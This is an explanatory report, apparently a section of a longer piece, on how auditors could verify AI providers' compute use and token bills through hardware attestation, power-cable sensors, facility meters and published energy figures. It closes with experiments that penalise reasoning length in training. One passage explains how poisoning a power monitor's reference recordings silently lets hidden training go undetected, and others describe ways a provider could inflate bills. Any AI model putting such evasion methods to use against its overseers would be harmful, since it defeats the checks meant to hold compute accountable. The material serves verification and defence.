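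Outside reviewers don't reliably find these flaws. The company teemoon had reviewed dozens of NEAR AI's software releases and noticed the missing password as early as August, but missed the two steps the attacker used. Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, missed an encryption flaw in another service, Venice. Apart from a 2025 audit of one shared component, Miller found no professional audits of this software.

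Customers also have to trust Intel, AMD or Nvidia, whose keys make the attestations credible. Anyone who obtained a signing key from a chip could forge attestations. The provider, who may be the one under suspicion, also has physical access to the machine. The weaknesses Wang lists for this approach include proprietary hardware and side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing or power use. A zero-knowledge proof avoids these risks because the customer can check it without knowing which machine produced it.

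A regulator could use either method to check a company's computing as a whole. Anthropic suggests that regulators could ask for proofs of all the inference a company reports over a given period, to check whether it is using its chips to serve customers rather than to train stronger models. 孙 points out that these proofs would show that the reported inference took place, but wouldn't rule out the company training other models at the same time. Signed receipts have the same gap because they don't cover work done on machines without a meter.

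## Measuring power at the machine

Electricity use also reflects work that receipts and proofs miss, because each operation on a chip takes energy whether or not the provider logs it. An auditor with a sensor on the power cable can collect evidence that never passes through the provider's software. Researchers have mostly used such sensors to look for hidden training. For reasoning models, the readings could show how busy a machine was and put an upper limit on how many tokens a facility can plausibly claim to have generated.

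### Reading the current from outside

GPUs measure their own power use and temperature, but the operator controls the software that reads these values. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that an operator could make up the readings or replay old ones from a permitted job. If an auditor put a sensor on the power cable, the operator would have to change the work itself to change the reading, and doing so usually slows the work down.

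The sensor is a Rogowski coil, a loop of coiled wire that clips around a cable. When the current in the cable changes, the magnetic field around it changes too, which produces a small voltage in the coil. A recorder samples that voltage many thousands of times per second.

The coil responds only to changes in current. The coil used in these studies filters out anything slower than about 34 cycles per second, so it records the pattern of the chip's activity but not the steady level of the current. An auditor who wants to measure total energy also needs an ordinary power meter.

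The pattern is enough to recognize some kinds of work. In training, the chip regularly pauses its heavy arithmetic to update the model's weights, and the current dips. Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings of one Nvidia H200 chip running 17 open-weight models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it hadn't been trained on.

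### Checking a chip against its declared work

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether an auditor could detect undeclared work without any examples of it. Kimpson clamped a Rogowski coil to the supply cable of one H200 and recorded the current for 23.4 hours while the chip was idle, training or running inference. All the AI work used one small model with 168 million parameters.

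Kimpson divided the recordings into five-second windows and described each by 25 features, such as how quickly the current fluctuated. He then fitted a one-class model, which learns what one category looks like and scores how unusual each new window is, to declared work (generating tokens, reading prompts and idling). He set the threshold so that only 5% of windows in a separate set of declared recordings scored above it. The monitor raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold.

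The model flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained undeclared training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in several ways. On the test day, he hid short episodes of training within ordinary inference. The monitor detected all 188 that he scored, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. Kimpson counted 47 of these as detected even though an alarm was already on when they began.

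The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for almost all of that time and generated tokens for only about 28 minutes. It raised none during those minutes, but a test that short can't rule out a rate of up to about six per hour. A busy service generates tokens all day, so inspectors would need a much longer test to know how often they would have to investigate false alarms.

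An alarm also shows only that the work differs from the declaration. Undeclared non-AI programs kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time.

### Why a corrupted reference fails silently

The monitor compares each measurement with reference recordings, which the auditor has to make on the operator's own chip. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor will not flag training later.

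Adding a small amount of training to the threshold set can make the monitor miss a hidden run. The set had 340 windows, and the threshold leaves 5% of the set above it. Adding 18 windows of training brought training to 5% of the set. Because training windows score high, the threshold rose to their level, and the monitor missed every window of the hidden run that most resembled declared work.

The failure is silent because a higher threshold also means fewer alarms on declared work, so the monitor seems to be working well. An honest omission from the reference can be easier to notice. When Kimpson left out idling, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time.

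An auditor can test the monitor by running known training, but this doesn't always reveal the problem. With the 18 extra windows, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training, so it would have passed. Kimpson recommends that auditors watch the reference recording to make sure no training takes place, and test the monitor with work that closely resembles the declared work. They should also record on several days, because a monitor whose reference came from about four minutes of token generation wrongly flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

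### What the current shows about a reasoning trace

Kimpson's method separates training from inference, but it doesn't count tokens or divide a chip's energy among the requests in a batch. It also distinguishes reading prompts from generating tokens, since the monitor flagged every window of prompt reading when the reference didn't include any. An auditor could perhaps use this to estimate how many hours a chip spent generating. But useful reasoning and filler come from the same process, and nothing in the study suggests their currents differ.

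Other physical signals do reveal the length of an output, at least when a machine handles one request at a time. *Kraken* (2026) shows that the model's separate passes for outputs of one to five tokens are clearly visible in the radiation from a GPU. *PAGE404* (2026) estimates the output length of single requests from delays in moving data between memories.

Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, used a neighbouring GPU to infer output length by timing its own memory reads. The estimates ranked outputs by length almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.99) for models of up to 14 billion parameters. But the method failed on about a third of newly started model processes, and the signal was too weak on a production system that moved data in bursts. These are attacks on customers' privacy, but an auditor could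 use the same signals with permission.

Batching is the main obstacle, because a machine that makes 40 passes per second could be generating 40 tokens per second for one customer or 2,560 for a batch of 64. *Kraken* found that larger batches take longer, but the increase isn't proportional and depends on the software and the chip.

A count of passes could still limit how many output tokens a provider can truthfully bill for one request, because a request normally gets at most one token per pass. If the machine made 3,000 passes between receiving the prompt and finishing the answer, a bill for 12,000 output tokens would be false. Speculative decoding would raise the limit, since one pass can then yield several tokens. The auditor would also need to know which machine handled the request. None of these studies tested such a check on a commercial service.

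Network traffic offers less information about hidden reasoning. Many services send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it. *NetEcho* (2025) uses the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets to estimate how many tokens arrive together, and *Whisper Leak* (2025) uses them to infer the topic of a conversation. If the reasoning trace stays on the provider's servers, the only sign of it in this traffic is the delay before the answer begins.

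An auditor could instead put network taps inside the data center. According to MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, taps must intercept almost all communication with the AI chips to be effective. A tap located before the point where the provider removes the trace could log the trace for a later rerun. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes combining taps with recomputation and physical monitoring.

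### From energy to computation

A meter at the entrance to a data center covers thousands of chips at once, but loses most of the detail. Large training runs remain recognizable because their chips compute and exchange data in a cycle that repeats about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports simulations in which two meter readings per second were enough to detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs. Inference has no such cycle because the mix of requests changes at every step, so total energy is the useful reading for checking token counts.

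It is difficult to estimate how much computation a chip has done from the energy it used, because the energy per operation varies. In a second paper, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured an A100, an older Nvidia chip, and found that one arithmetic operation took between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Most of the difference came from the number format. Even among 16-bit operations, the energy varied from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, depending mainly on the numbers involved.

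An auditor who knows the declared work and the total energy can calculate how much undeclared work the energy might also have paid for:

hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × uncertainty in energy per operation + uncertainty in background energy) / lowest energy per hidden operation

Suppose the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity. The uncertainty is 2.19 − 1.10 = 1.09 picojoules per declared operation, and a hidden operation might add as little as 0.51. The uncertain background energy could pay for another 26% of capacity. The limit, as a share of capacity, is

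0.42 × 1.09 / 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

The meter therefore can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip could do in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work might use a faster format. Real workloads may not reach this worst case, but the researchers built runs that hid 41%.

They reduced the limit to 5.9% by assuming that the auditor could rerun the declared work, knew the chip's clock speed, and could make certain assumptions about the hidden work and the background power. Auditors do not yet have a deployable way to verify the clock speed.

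The calculation also assumes that the declared work took place. An auditor checking a disputed token bill wants to confirm this, but a power meter can't do so.

### Comparing a facility's total with its bills

A facility's total energy can still expose a large overcount across all its customers. If the auditor knows the least energy that a token could plausibly take,

tokens generated ≤ total energy / lowest plausible energy per token

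In an invented example, a data center draws 10 megawatts for a day, using 240 megawatt-hours (MWh). The auditor estimates that the facility uses between 0.5 and 1 watt-hour per 1,000 output tokens, including cooling, idle machines and processing prompts. The table shows what the auditor could conclude from three reported totals.

| Output tokens reported for the day | Energy they should take | Conclusion |
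|---|---|---|
| 600 billion | 300–600 MWh | At least 120 billion tokens too many |
| 400 billion | 200–400 MWh | Consistent with the meter |
| 200 billion | 100–200 MWh | At least 40 MWh unexplained |

The unexplained energy in the last row might come from training, or from attempts that the provider discarded and never reported.

Consistent totals don't prove the bills are right. If the true figure were 0.8 watt-hours per 1,000 tokens, the facility would have generated only 300 billion tokens, and a quarter of the 400 billion in the second row would be false. The total also doesn't show which customers paid for them.

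A narrower energy range would make the check stronger. Operators already have a reason to track tokens per second per watt, which is essentially the inverse of energy per token (*Where Do the Joules Go?*, 2026). But energy per token varies with the model and the workload. *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode* (2026) relates it to how much data the chip reads from memory and how long each step takes. *Towards Green AI* (2026) found that later tokens in an output tend to take more energy than earlier ones, so energy per token measured on short answers would be too low for long traces.

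The rate also has to include the whole facility's energy use. *Collecting Infrastructure-Level Measures for Energy Analysis in Modern Computing Infrastructures* (2026) found that the GPUs' own counters understated facility energy by a factor of at least 2.4. An auditor who applied a rate based on those counters to a facility meter's reading would set the token limit more than twice as high as it should be.

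A provider could run pointless work to use more electricity, and the cost of the power would do little to deter it. The 120 billion extra tokens in the first row would need at least 60 MWh, which would cost $4,800 at $80 per MWh, and would bring in $1.2 million at $10 per million tokens. A greater obstacle is that the provider would also need enough spare chips to draw another 2.5 megawatts all day.

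The comparison requires a complete list of the bills for that facility. The provider could commit to the list, and customers could then check that it included their own bills. *Token-as-a-Utility* (2026) describes a more detailed check, in which one meter at the service's entrance and another in the software that runs the model must agree on the token count of every request. This could catch metering faults, but it wouldn't give an outsider independent evidence because both meters are part of the service.

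Companies may be more willing to accept a power meter than an inspection of their logs. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that the coarse data from such sensors can be an advantage when leaks of commercial information are a concern.

The auditor also has to make sure that the meter covers every power line. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, describes a check that compares a meter on the supply line with the sum of the meters further down. Apart from small losses, any difference is unmetered load. On the Caltech campus, two meters on either side of a transformer agreed to within about 0.02% of the load. In a 10-megawatt facility, the same precision would be about 2 kilowatts, well below the roughly 26 kilowatts that 16 H100 chips draw with their servers and cooling. Grid meters wouldn't record electricity that a company generated on site, as *How to Catch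 a GPU* (2026) also points out, so inspectors would have to look for generators too.

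## Energy figures for deployed reasoning models

An auditor comparing a facility's bills with its electricity meter needs to know how much energy a token or a request uses. Providers have published very few of these figures. The best known come from Google and OpenAI, date from 2025 and describe typical chatbot use. Researchers have measured open-weight models in far more detail, and some use those measurements to estimate how much energy closed models use.

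### What goes into the energy of one request

The accelerator, the chip that runs the model, uses only part of the energy. The host server also draws power, and so do the machines that a provider keeps idle in case demand rises. Cooling and power distribution use more, and operators measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total energy divided by the energy that reaches the computers.

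Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured all of these for text prompts to Google's Gemini assistant in May 2025. In simplified form, their calculation is

energy per prompt = (accelerators + host servers + idle machines) × PUE / number of prompts

The accelerators used 0.14 watt-hours (Wh) per prompt, the host servers 0.06 and the idle machines 0.02, for a subtotal of 0.22 Wh. Data-center overhead, at a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of about 1.09, brings the total to 0.24 Wh. The calculation excludes training, users' own devices and the networks outside Google's control.

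The measurement boundary greatly affects the result. When Elsworth and colleagues counted only the accelerators in the most efficient data centers, the figure fell to 0.10 Wh.

Google calculates energy per prompt by dividing its total energy over a day or longer by the number of prompts. Working out the energy of a single request is harder, because all the requests in a batch share each read of the model's weights from memory. Adolf (2026) calculates in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* that reading a compressed 70-billion-parameter model from 2017 server memory takes about 1.1 joules. If 32 requests share the read, each accounts for about 0.03 joules. The ML.ENERGY project at the University of Michigan found in *Where Do the Joules Go?* that larger batches reduced the measured energy per token by a factor of three to five.

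Long reasoning traces make this sharing less efficient. The machine stores intermediate results for every token in a trace, so a long trace takes up memory that other requests could have used. The ML.ENERGY team ran Qwen 3 32B on one Nvidia B200 chip, both for conversation without reasoning and for problem solving with reasoning. The chip could handle 512 conversations at once but only 128 problems. Each problem took 11 times as many tokens, and each token took 0.312 joules instead of 0.151. A response therefore used 23 times as much energy, 2,192 joules compared with 95. Multiplying the longer token count by the energy per token of ordinary chat would give only about half the true figure.

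Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, let four reasoning models write up to 128,000 tokens. Energy per token was 2.0 to 4.9 times as high in the last 8,000 tokens as in the first 8,000. By then the machines were running 63–81% fewer requests at once, but still drew 78–94% of their initial power.

A provider can divide a machine's energy use among requests in more than one way. If it assigns the energy equally to every token, customers with short requests are assigned some of the energy used for other customers' long traces.

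### The 2025 figures from Google and OpenAI

Google published the method behind its 0.24 Wh figure, but the figure can't be used to estimate the energy of a reasoning trace. Google gave no separate figure for prompts that involved reasoning, and it didn't disclose answer lengths or the mix of models. Mytton points out in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* that Google's paper also doesn't precisely define a prompt.

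Google calculates the average energy per prompt for each model and ranks the models by that average. It then counts prompts in that order and reports the average for the model that served the middle one, so the figure isn't quite the median of individual prompts.

This can hide long traces. For example, suppose 90% of prompts take 0.24 Wh each and the other 10%, which produce long traces, take 12 Wh. If one model serves them all, it averages 1.42 Wh per prompt, which is also what Google's method would give. If the provider moves the long-trace prompts to a second model that uses just as much energy for them, the result drops to 0.24 Wh, although total consumption hasn't changed.

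OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 Wh. Elsworth and colleagues note that he didn't explain how OpenAI arrived at the number or what it included. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* gives an outside estimate of roughly 0.3 Wh for a typical query to GPT-4o, a model without a reasoning trace. Based on these two figures, a short chatbot answer in 2025 probably used a few tenths of a watt-hour.

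Both disclosures are old for this field. Google reported that the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, so such figures can go out of date within months, and longer reasoning could raise energy use again. Adolf was still relying on both disclosures in October 2026. Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) reported that no AI company had published a comparison of its own models' energy use.

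### Why a median or an average hides long traces

In another invented example, a service handles 1,000 requests. Most use 0.3 Wh each, but some use 15 Wh because the model's reasoning is fifty times as long.

| Share of long requests | Median | Average | Share of all energy used by long requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 Wh | 0.30 Wh | 0% |
| 1% | 0.3 Wh | 0.45 Wh | 34% |
| 5% | 0.3 Wh | 1.04 Wh | 72% |
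| 10% | 0.3 Wh | 1.77 Wh | 85% |

The median stays at 0.3 Wh in every row while total consumption rises almost sixfold, so multiplying the median by the number of requests would badly underestimate the total. The average gives the right total, but when 5% of requests are long, the average is 1.04 Wh and no request uses close to that amount. A customer who relied on that average would overestimate their own use by a factor of three if their questions were short and underestimate it by a factor of 14 if they were hard.

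Google chose the median because a few prompts with high token counts, or on underused machines, can distort an average. The median is a sensible way to describe a typical user, but an auditor of reasoning models also needs to count those few prompts because they may account for most of the compute.

In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025), Microsoft researchers Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues estimated the size of this effect for a large service. They put the median query at 0.31 Wh. A billion ordinary queries a day would take 0.7 gigawatt-hours, or 0.7 Wh each, which is more than twice the median, partly because the total includes a 31% allowance for networking, spare machines and uneven demand. If 10% of the queries were long, the total would rise to 1.7 gigawatt-hours.

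### Newer figures for heavier use

Berget AI, a small Swedish provider, has published some more recent figures. Its *New open-source method shows the same AI request emits 8.5 times more* (2026) reports that a typical request to Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the company hosts, uses about 4 Wh. Such a request has 5,000 input tokens and 387 output tokens, too few for long reasoning. Berget AI calculates the figure for each request using an open-source formula that outsiders can inspect. Some of the inputs are its own measurements, such as the 236 watts that an idle Nvidia B300 chip draws.

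The 4 Wh figure seems to leave out cooling. Berget AI gives the same energy figure for Sweden and Texas, although it puts PUE at about 1.15 in the Nordic countries and close to 1.8 in hot climates. It also says the request emits 3.2 grams of carbon dioxide in Texas, 90% of it from electricity, at 333 grams per kilowatt-hour. Those figures imply about 8.6 Wh of electricity, more than twice the stated energy.

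AI agents can use far more energy than chatbots because one instruction may set off hundreds of model calls. Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, a repost from the newsletter The Climate Brink, describes the reassuring 2025 figures as hard to reconcile with forecasts that AI data centers will use around 12% of US electricity by 2030. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather calculated from his own agent's history that his median prompt used about 600 times as much energy as a chatbot query, or roughly 150 Wh. (Fast Company Middle East printed the figure as 150 *kilowatt*-hours, which doesn't fit the ratio.) This is an estimate for one heavy user, but it shows that a chatbot median is a poor guide to the energy agents use.

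### Measurements with reasoning on and off

Many open-weight models can answer with or without a reasoning trace, so researchers can measure how much energy the trace adds. Yang and Armour compared the two modes in 44 pairs, each with the same weights and hardware, on seven tests of skills such as maths, coding and tool use. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) compares the modes on two sets of maths problems and counts the energy used by the whole machine, not just the GPU. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compares reasoning models with other models of roughly similar size.

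| Study | Comparison | Energy with reasoning, relative to without |
|---|---|---|
| *Where Does the Energy Go?* | Same model, school competition maths (MATH-500) | 1.2 times |
| *Where Does the Energy Go?* | Same model, harder competition maths (AIME) | 1.8 times |
| Yang and Armour | 44 pairs with the same weights, seven tests | 3.7 times on average |
| *Where Do the Joules Go?* | Qwen 3 32B, problem solving compared with conversation | 23 times |
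| *MÖVE* | Three pairs of different models | 1.7, 3.7 and 14.3 times |

The ratios differ mainly because the studies compare different things. The factor of 23 reflects a change of both task and mode, and a maths problem needs a longer answer than small talk even without a reasoning trace. The *MÖVE* ratios also include differences between models. The ratio of 14.3, for instance, is between Alibaba's Qwen3 4B and Google's smaller Gemma2 2B.

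Yang and Armour's 3.7 is the best single number for the effect of turning reasoning on, because everything else stays the same and the sample is large. It is probably too low for services that allow very long traces, because Yang and Armour capped the length of each output. The caps cut off 17% of the responses with reasoning but only 3% of those without.

*Where Does the Energy Go?* found that energy per token differed by less than 0.4% between the two modes, so the extra energy came almost entirely from the extra tokens. This seems to contradict the finding that long traces increase the energy used per token. But the GPU used about 17.5 joules per token, 56 times as much as in the Qwen measurement with reasoning. The models and chips differ, but a gap that large suggests that the machine was handling very few requests at once. In that case, a long trace doesn't displace other requests,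 so the energy per token stays the same.

The number of requests that share a machine also explains why some older benchmarks gave much higher figures. AI Energy Score, a project that rates the efficiency of models, runs one request at a time so that results are easy to compare. Its figure for Llama 3.1 70B, which Oviedo and colleagues adjusted for number format, was 1.01 Wh per query. Two measurements of the same model under more realistic conditions were 0.04 and 0.05 Wh. An auditor who used the first figure for a busy service would overestimate its energy use by a factor of at least 20, and could wrongly accuse an honest provider of inflating its token count.

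Even under realistic conditions, token counts are an unreliable guide to energy use when the models differ. In 18–24% of the pairs of model setups in Yang and Armour's data, the setup that generated more tokens used less energy. Of two Gemma models that generated almost the same number of tokens, one used 23 times as much energy as the other.

### Estimating closed models from outside

Researchers can't attach a meter to GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so they have to infer the energy from what they can observe. Oviedo and colleagues calculate it from the speed of a whole machine:

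energy per query = PUE × power of the machine × output tokens / tokens per second for all customers

Suppose a machine with eight GPUs draws 7 kilowatts and generates 3,000 tokens per second in total, in a facility with a PUE of 1.2. A 300-token answer uses 1.2 × 7 × 300 / 3,000 = 0.84 kilojoules, or 0.23 Wh. An answer with a 5,000-token trace uses about 3.9 Wh.

The team repeated this calculation 10,000 times with different lengths, power levels and PUEs, using published speeds for three open-weight models with more than 200 billion parameters. For ordinary queries, the middle half of the results ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 Wh. For long queries, typically with 5,000 output tokens, the median was 3.91 Wh and the middle half ranged from 2.15 to 7.05 Wh.

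The estimate for long queries is probably too low. The published speeds covered outputs of up to 4,000 tokens, and the researchers assumed the same speeds for longer outputs, though they acknowledge that real machines slow down. In Yang and Armour's longest runs, throughput fell to between 19% and 46% of its initial level. The estimates also rely on hardware that providers are replacing with more efficient chips, which tends to make the estimates too high.

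The most ambitious attempt to estimate the energy use of closed models is CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range), which Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company, released in September 2026. The company's founders, Sasha Luccioni and Boris Gamazaychikov, previously worked on AI Energy Score. The company measured more than 20 open-weight models with between 20 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters, in over 2,400 test runs that processed more than 425 million tokens. The tests varied the hardware, the batch size and how the software spread a model over several chips.

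CLEER then matches each closed model to open ones that perform similarly. Saporiti (2026) explains in *Energia, quanto consuma l'intelligenza artificiale?* that the match uses the model's published speed. CLEER takes the energy measured for the open models as its estimate for the closed one, then adds host servers, idle capacity, cooling and hardware manufacturing.

By these estimates, the same task can take more than 30 times as much energy with one model as with another. Larger models such as Claude Opus use nearly four times as much on average as light ones such as Claude Haiku, and a typical agent session uses 27 times as much as a typical chat. Saporiti notes that Anthropic's models had the highest estimates and that the estimates still didn't cover GPT-6 and Gemini 4 in October 2026.

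However, speed is an ambiguous guide to a model's energy use. A closed model may answer slowly because it is large, which raises the energy per token, or because the provider runs many requests at once on each machine, which lowers it. Speculative decoding also makes a model faster without making it smaller. CLEER's range of test conditions should account for some of this uncertainty, but only the provider knows which conditions apply to a given service.

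CLEER's estimates for Gemini depend on a figure from Google, so any error in that figure carries over to them. Gemini runs on Google's own chips, and outsiders have no accessible tool for measuring the chips' energy use directly. Sustainable AI Group therefore started from the accelerator energy that Google published in 2025 and adjusted it for each model's performance.

CLEER's biggest limitation for reasoning models is that it gives every model the same number of tokens. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* states that the differences mainly reflect energy intensity, not verbosity. If model A uses 0.5 Wh per 1,000 tokens and model B uses 0.3 Wh, CLEER would rank B as more efficient. But if A needs 2,000 tokens for a task and B needs 10,000, A uses 1 Wh and B uses 3 Wh.

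Fowler, Almatov and Fein (2026) account for verbosity in *Vals Environmental Impacts Report*. Their company, Vals AI, tests models on long tasks in fields such as finance, law and coding. The team recorded how many tokens each open-weight model generated and entered the counts into EcoLogits, a program that estimates energy use from token and parameter counts. Running all 2,157 tasks would take an estimated 23.8 kWh with Ling 3.0 Flash and 1,700 kWh with Kimi K3, or about 11 Wh and almost 800 Wh per task, respectively.

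The token counts in this report were observed, but the energy per token was calculated using assumptions about hardware. EcoLogits may also overestimate energy use overall. Elsworth and colleagues cite a 2025 result from its calculator of 1.83 to 6.95 Wh for a 50-token answer, far above other estimates from that year. However, Fowler and colleagues underestimate energy use by leaving out the energy needed to read input, which can be considerable for agents that process the same long context many times. The ranking of models is therefore more reliable than the estimates in kilowatt-hours.

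Even the ranking of models by energy use needs some care. Fowler and colleagues write that DeepSeek V4 Pro has roughly the same footprint as Kimi K3 at a fifteenth of the price per output token, but in their own results Kimi uses two to four times as much energy as DeepSeek, depending on the version.

CLEER and the Vals report complement each other because a task's energy is the number of tokens multiplied by the energy per token. Vals observed the tokens and CLEER measured the energy, at least for open-weight models. For a closed reasoning model, an outsider would have to combine CLEER's estimate with a token count from the provider.

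### What an auditor could check

All of these methods calculate energy from a token count, so they can't show whether the count is accurate. If a provider doubled the number of reasoning tokens on its bills, the estimated energy would double too. To check a bill against energy use, an auditor needs a reading that doesn't depend on the count, such as one from a sensor on the power supply.

The table lists the main inputs for a closed model and what an auditor could establish about each.

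| Input | What an auditor could check | What rests on the provider's word |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | The visible answer | The length of the hidden trace, without a rerun, a proof or an attested meter |
| Energy per token | Measurements of open-weight models on known hardware | The closed model's size, number format and chips |
| Speed | Response times, which any customer can record | The batch size and the shortcuts behind that speed |
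| Total energy | A meter on the facility's supply | Which models and customers used the electricity |
| Cooling and power distribution | PUE, from meters at the supply and at the computers | PUE, if the auditor has no access to the site |
| Idle machines | Periods of low power use | Which service the machines were on standby for |
| Number of requests | Customers' own records, for a sample | The total, and what counts as one request |

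Energy per token is the largest source of uncertainty. It varied three- to tenfold among the open-weight models that Yang and Armour ran on the same hardware, even after they excluded the highest and lowest tenth. The facility check in the previous section assumed a range of only 0.5 to 1 Wh per 1,000 tokens. To justify a range that narrow, an auditor would need to know which models the facility ran and how heavily it used its machines.

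Converting chip energy to facility energy adds a smaller uncertainty. Google's total was about 1.7 times its accelerator energy, while the infrastructure study in the previous section found a factor of at least 2.4. An auditor who didn't know which factor applied could be off by 40%, enough to hide a 20% overcount.

Providers could narrow these ranges without revealing any traces by publishing the energy per request for several bands of trace length, along with the number of requests in each band. If a service reported 950,000 requests at 0.3 Wh each and 50,000 at 15 Wh each, its total should come to 1,035 kWh. An auditor could compare that total with the metered energy use, but couldn't calculate a total from a median alone.

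## Experiments that train models under a compute penalty

A provider can influence how long a model reasons by penalising long reasoning during training. Researchers have tried many versions of this since 2025, mostly with small open-weight models and maths problems. Results ranged from models that kept their accuracy with less than half the tokens to models that stopped reasoning altogether.

### The basic objective

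Reasoning models learn much of their reasoning through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, software scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If only the answer counts, a correct answer earns the same with 50 tokens as with 2,000, as Lee, Lee and colleagues note in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026). To change that, developers can train the model to maximize

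expected reward − λ × cost

where λ is the compute price and the cost is usually the number of tokens. This is the metareasoning trade-off from the first section, which *Learning to select computations* (2017) described years before the first reasoning models.

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the penalty λ is 0.05 per thousand tokens. Using another 2,000 tokens then subtracts 0.10 from the reward, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 10 percentage points. An increase from 60% to 75% would be enough, but one from 90% to 98% would not. A problem that needs more than 20,000 tokens isn't worth attempting even if the model is certain to solve it.

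Most of these experiments use a training method called GRPO, which draws a group of attempts at the same problem and compares them:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation matters a great deal when the reward includes length.

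### Flat penalties

The simplest design charges every attempt for its length:

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − w × length / maximum length

Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, with w = 0.3 and a maximum of 8,192 tokens, which gives a penalty of about 0.037 per thousand tokens. The original model solved 88.8% of MATH-500, a set of school competition problems, using an average of 5,553 tokens. After 400 training steps, the trained model solved 86.8% using 3,279 tokens, a reduction that seems worthwhile for the small loss in accuracy. But after 1,200 steps, it solved 68.0% using 561 tokens.

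The final model did badly even on the reward it was trained to maximize. The reward formula, applied to the test results, gives about 0.68 for the original model, 0.75 at step 400 and 0.66 at the end. These figures are rough, because the token counts include the final answers and the test problems weren't the training problems. But they suggest that training cut token use further than the formula justified.

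*RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar failure in a model that predicts what a shopper will search for next. With a fixed penalty, the model at first scored 72.8% for quality with a median reasoning trace of 6 tokens. The share of responses with any trace then fell from 72% to 0.2%, and the model's final quality was 64.8%. The same training without a penalty reached 73.2% with a median trace of 62 tokens. The penalized model's searches still sounded natural, but they were much less related to what the shopper had been looking at.

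A flat penalty worked well in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2025), where a model reads a short story and says whether it has a plot hole. Ordinary reinforcement learning gave 88.7% accuracy with 115 tokens, and adding a penalty with w = 0.5 gave 91.9% with 17 tokens. The cut in length is a more solid result than the gain in accuracy, which comes to only two stories in a test set of about 62.

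### A target length in the prompt

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, let the user choose the length. They added an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each training problem and used the reward

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |target − length|

The resulting model, L1-Exact, missed the target by about 3% on average for maths, and by 20–40% for general knowledge and other subjects it hadn't trained on. Its accuracy was about 1% below that of a comparable model without length control.

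This reward can encourage padding. If the target is 3,000 tokens, a right answer that takes 1,000 earns only 0.4, while the same answer stretched to 3,000 earns 1. A second version, L1-Max, treats the target as a ceiling:

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) × [0.0003 × (target − length) + 0.5], kept between 0 and 1

L1-Max was trained with a reward that falls as answers get longer. With a target of 2,000 tokens, a right answer earns 0.8 at 1,000 tokens, 0.5 at 2,000 and 0.2 at 3,000. L1-Max matched the accuracy of the model without length control, often using as little as half the tokens of L1-Exact. When required to give short answers, L1-Max averaged 46.2% on four sets of maths problems with about 720 tokens, compared with 41.0% and about 750 tokens for the non-reasoning model it descends from.

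The Korean company Naver used both rewards to train its own reasoning model. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), the model trained for about 300 steps with the exact version, then about 100 with the ceiling version. The instruction was "Think for maximum N tokens", with N between 1,024 and 16,384.

### Penalties relative to other attempts

A flat penalty applies the same rate to hard and easy problems. Developers can instead compare each attempt with others at the same problem. *Re²* (2026) gives a reason to do so, reporting that among 128 attempts at one problem, the shorter ones were more often right. It explains that the long ones had typically gone wrong early and rarely recovered. This supports abandoning failing attempts sooner, but it doesn't show that cutting a long attempt short would make it right, since the early mistake caused both the length and the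 wrong answer.

The shopping model's developers built their final reward on such comparisons. For each input, they set a budget near the low end of the lengths of acceptable attempts, and charged only for the excess:

excess = (length − budget) / budget, or zero if the attempt is within budget

reward = quality × e^(−λ × excess)

With a budget of 20 tokens and λ = 0.2, an attempt of 30 tokens has an excess of 0.5 and keeps about 90% of its quality score. An attempt of 10 tokens gets no bonus, so training doesn't reward attempts for being shorter than necessary. Attempts below a quality threshold aren't penalized for length. Penalizing only acceptable attempts, and only above a budget, brought quality back up to 74.0%, which was most of the recovery from the flat penalty's failure. The final version also stopped short attempts from outranking clearly better ones. It scored 78.6% with a median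 of 14 tokens, better and shorter than training on quality alone.

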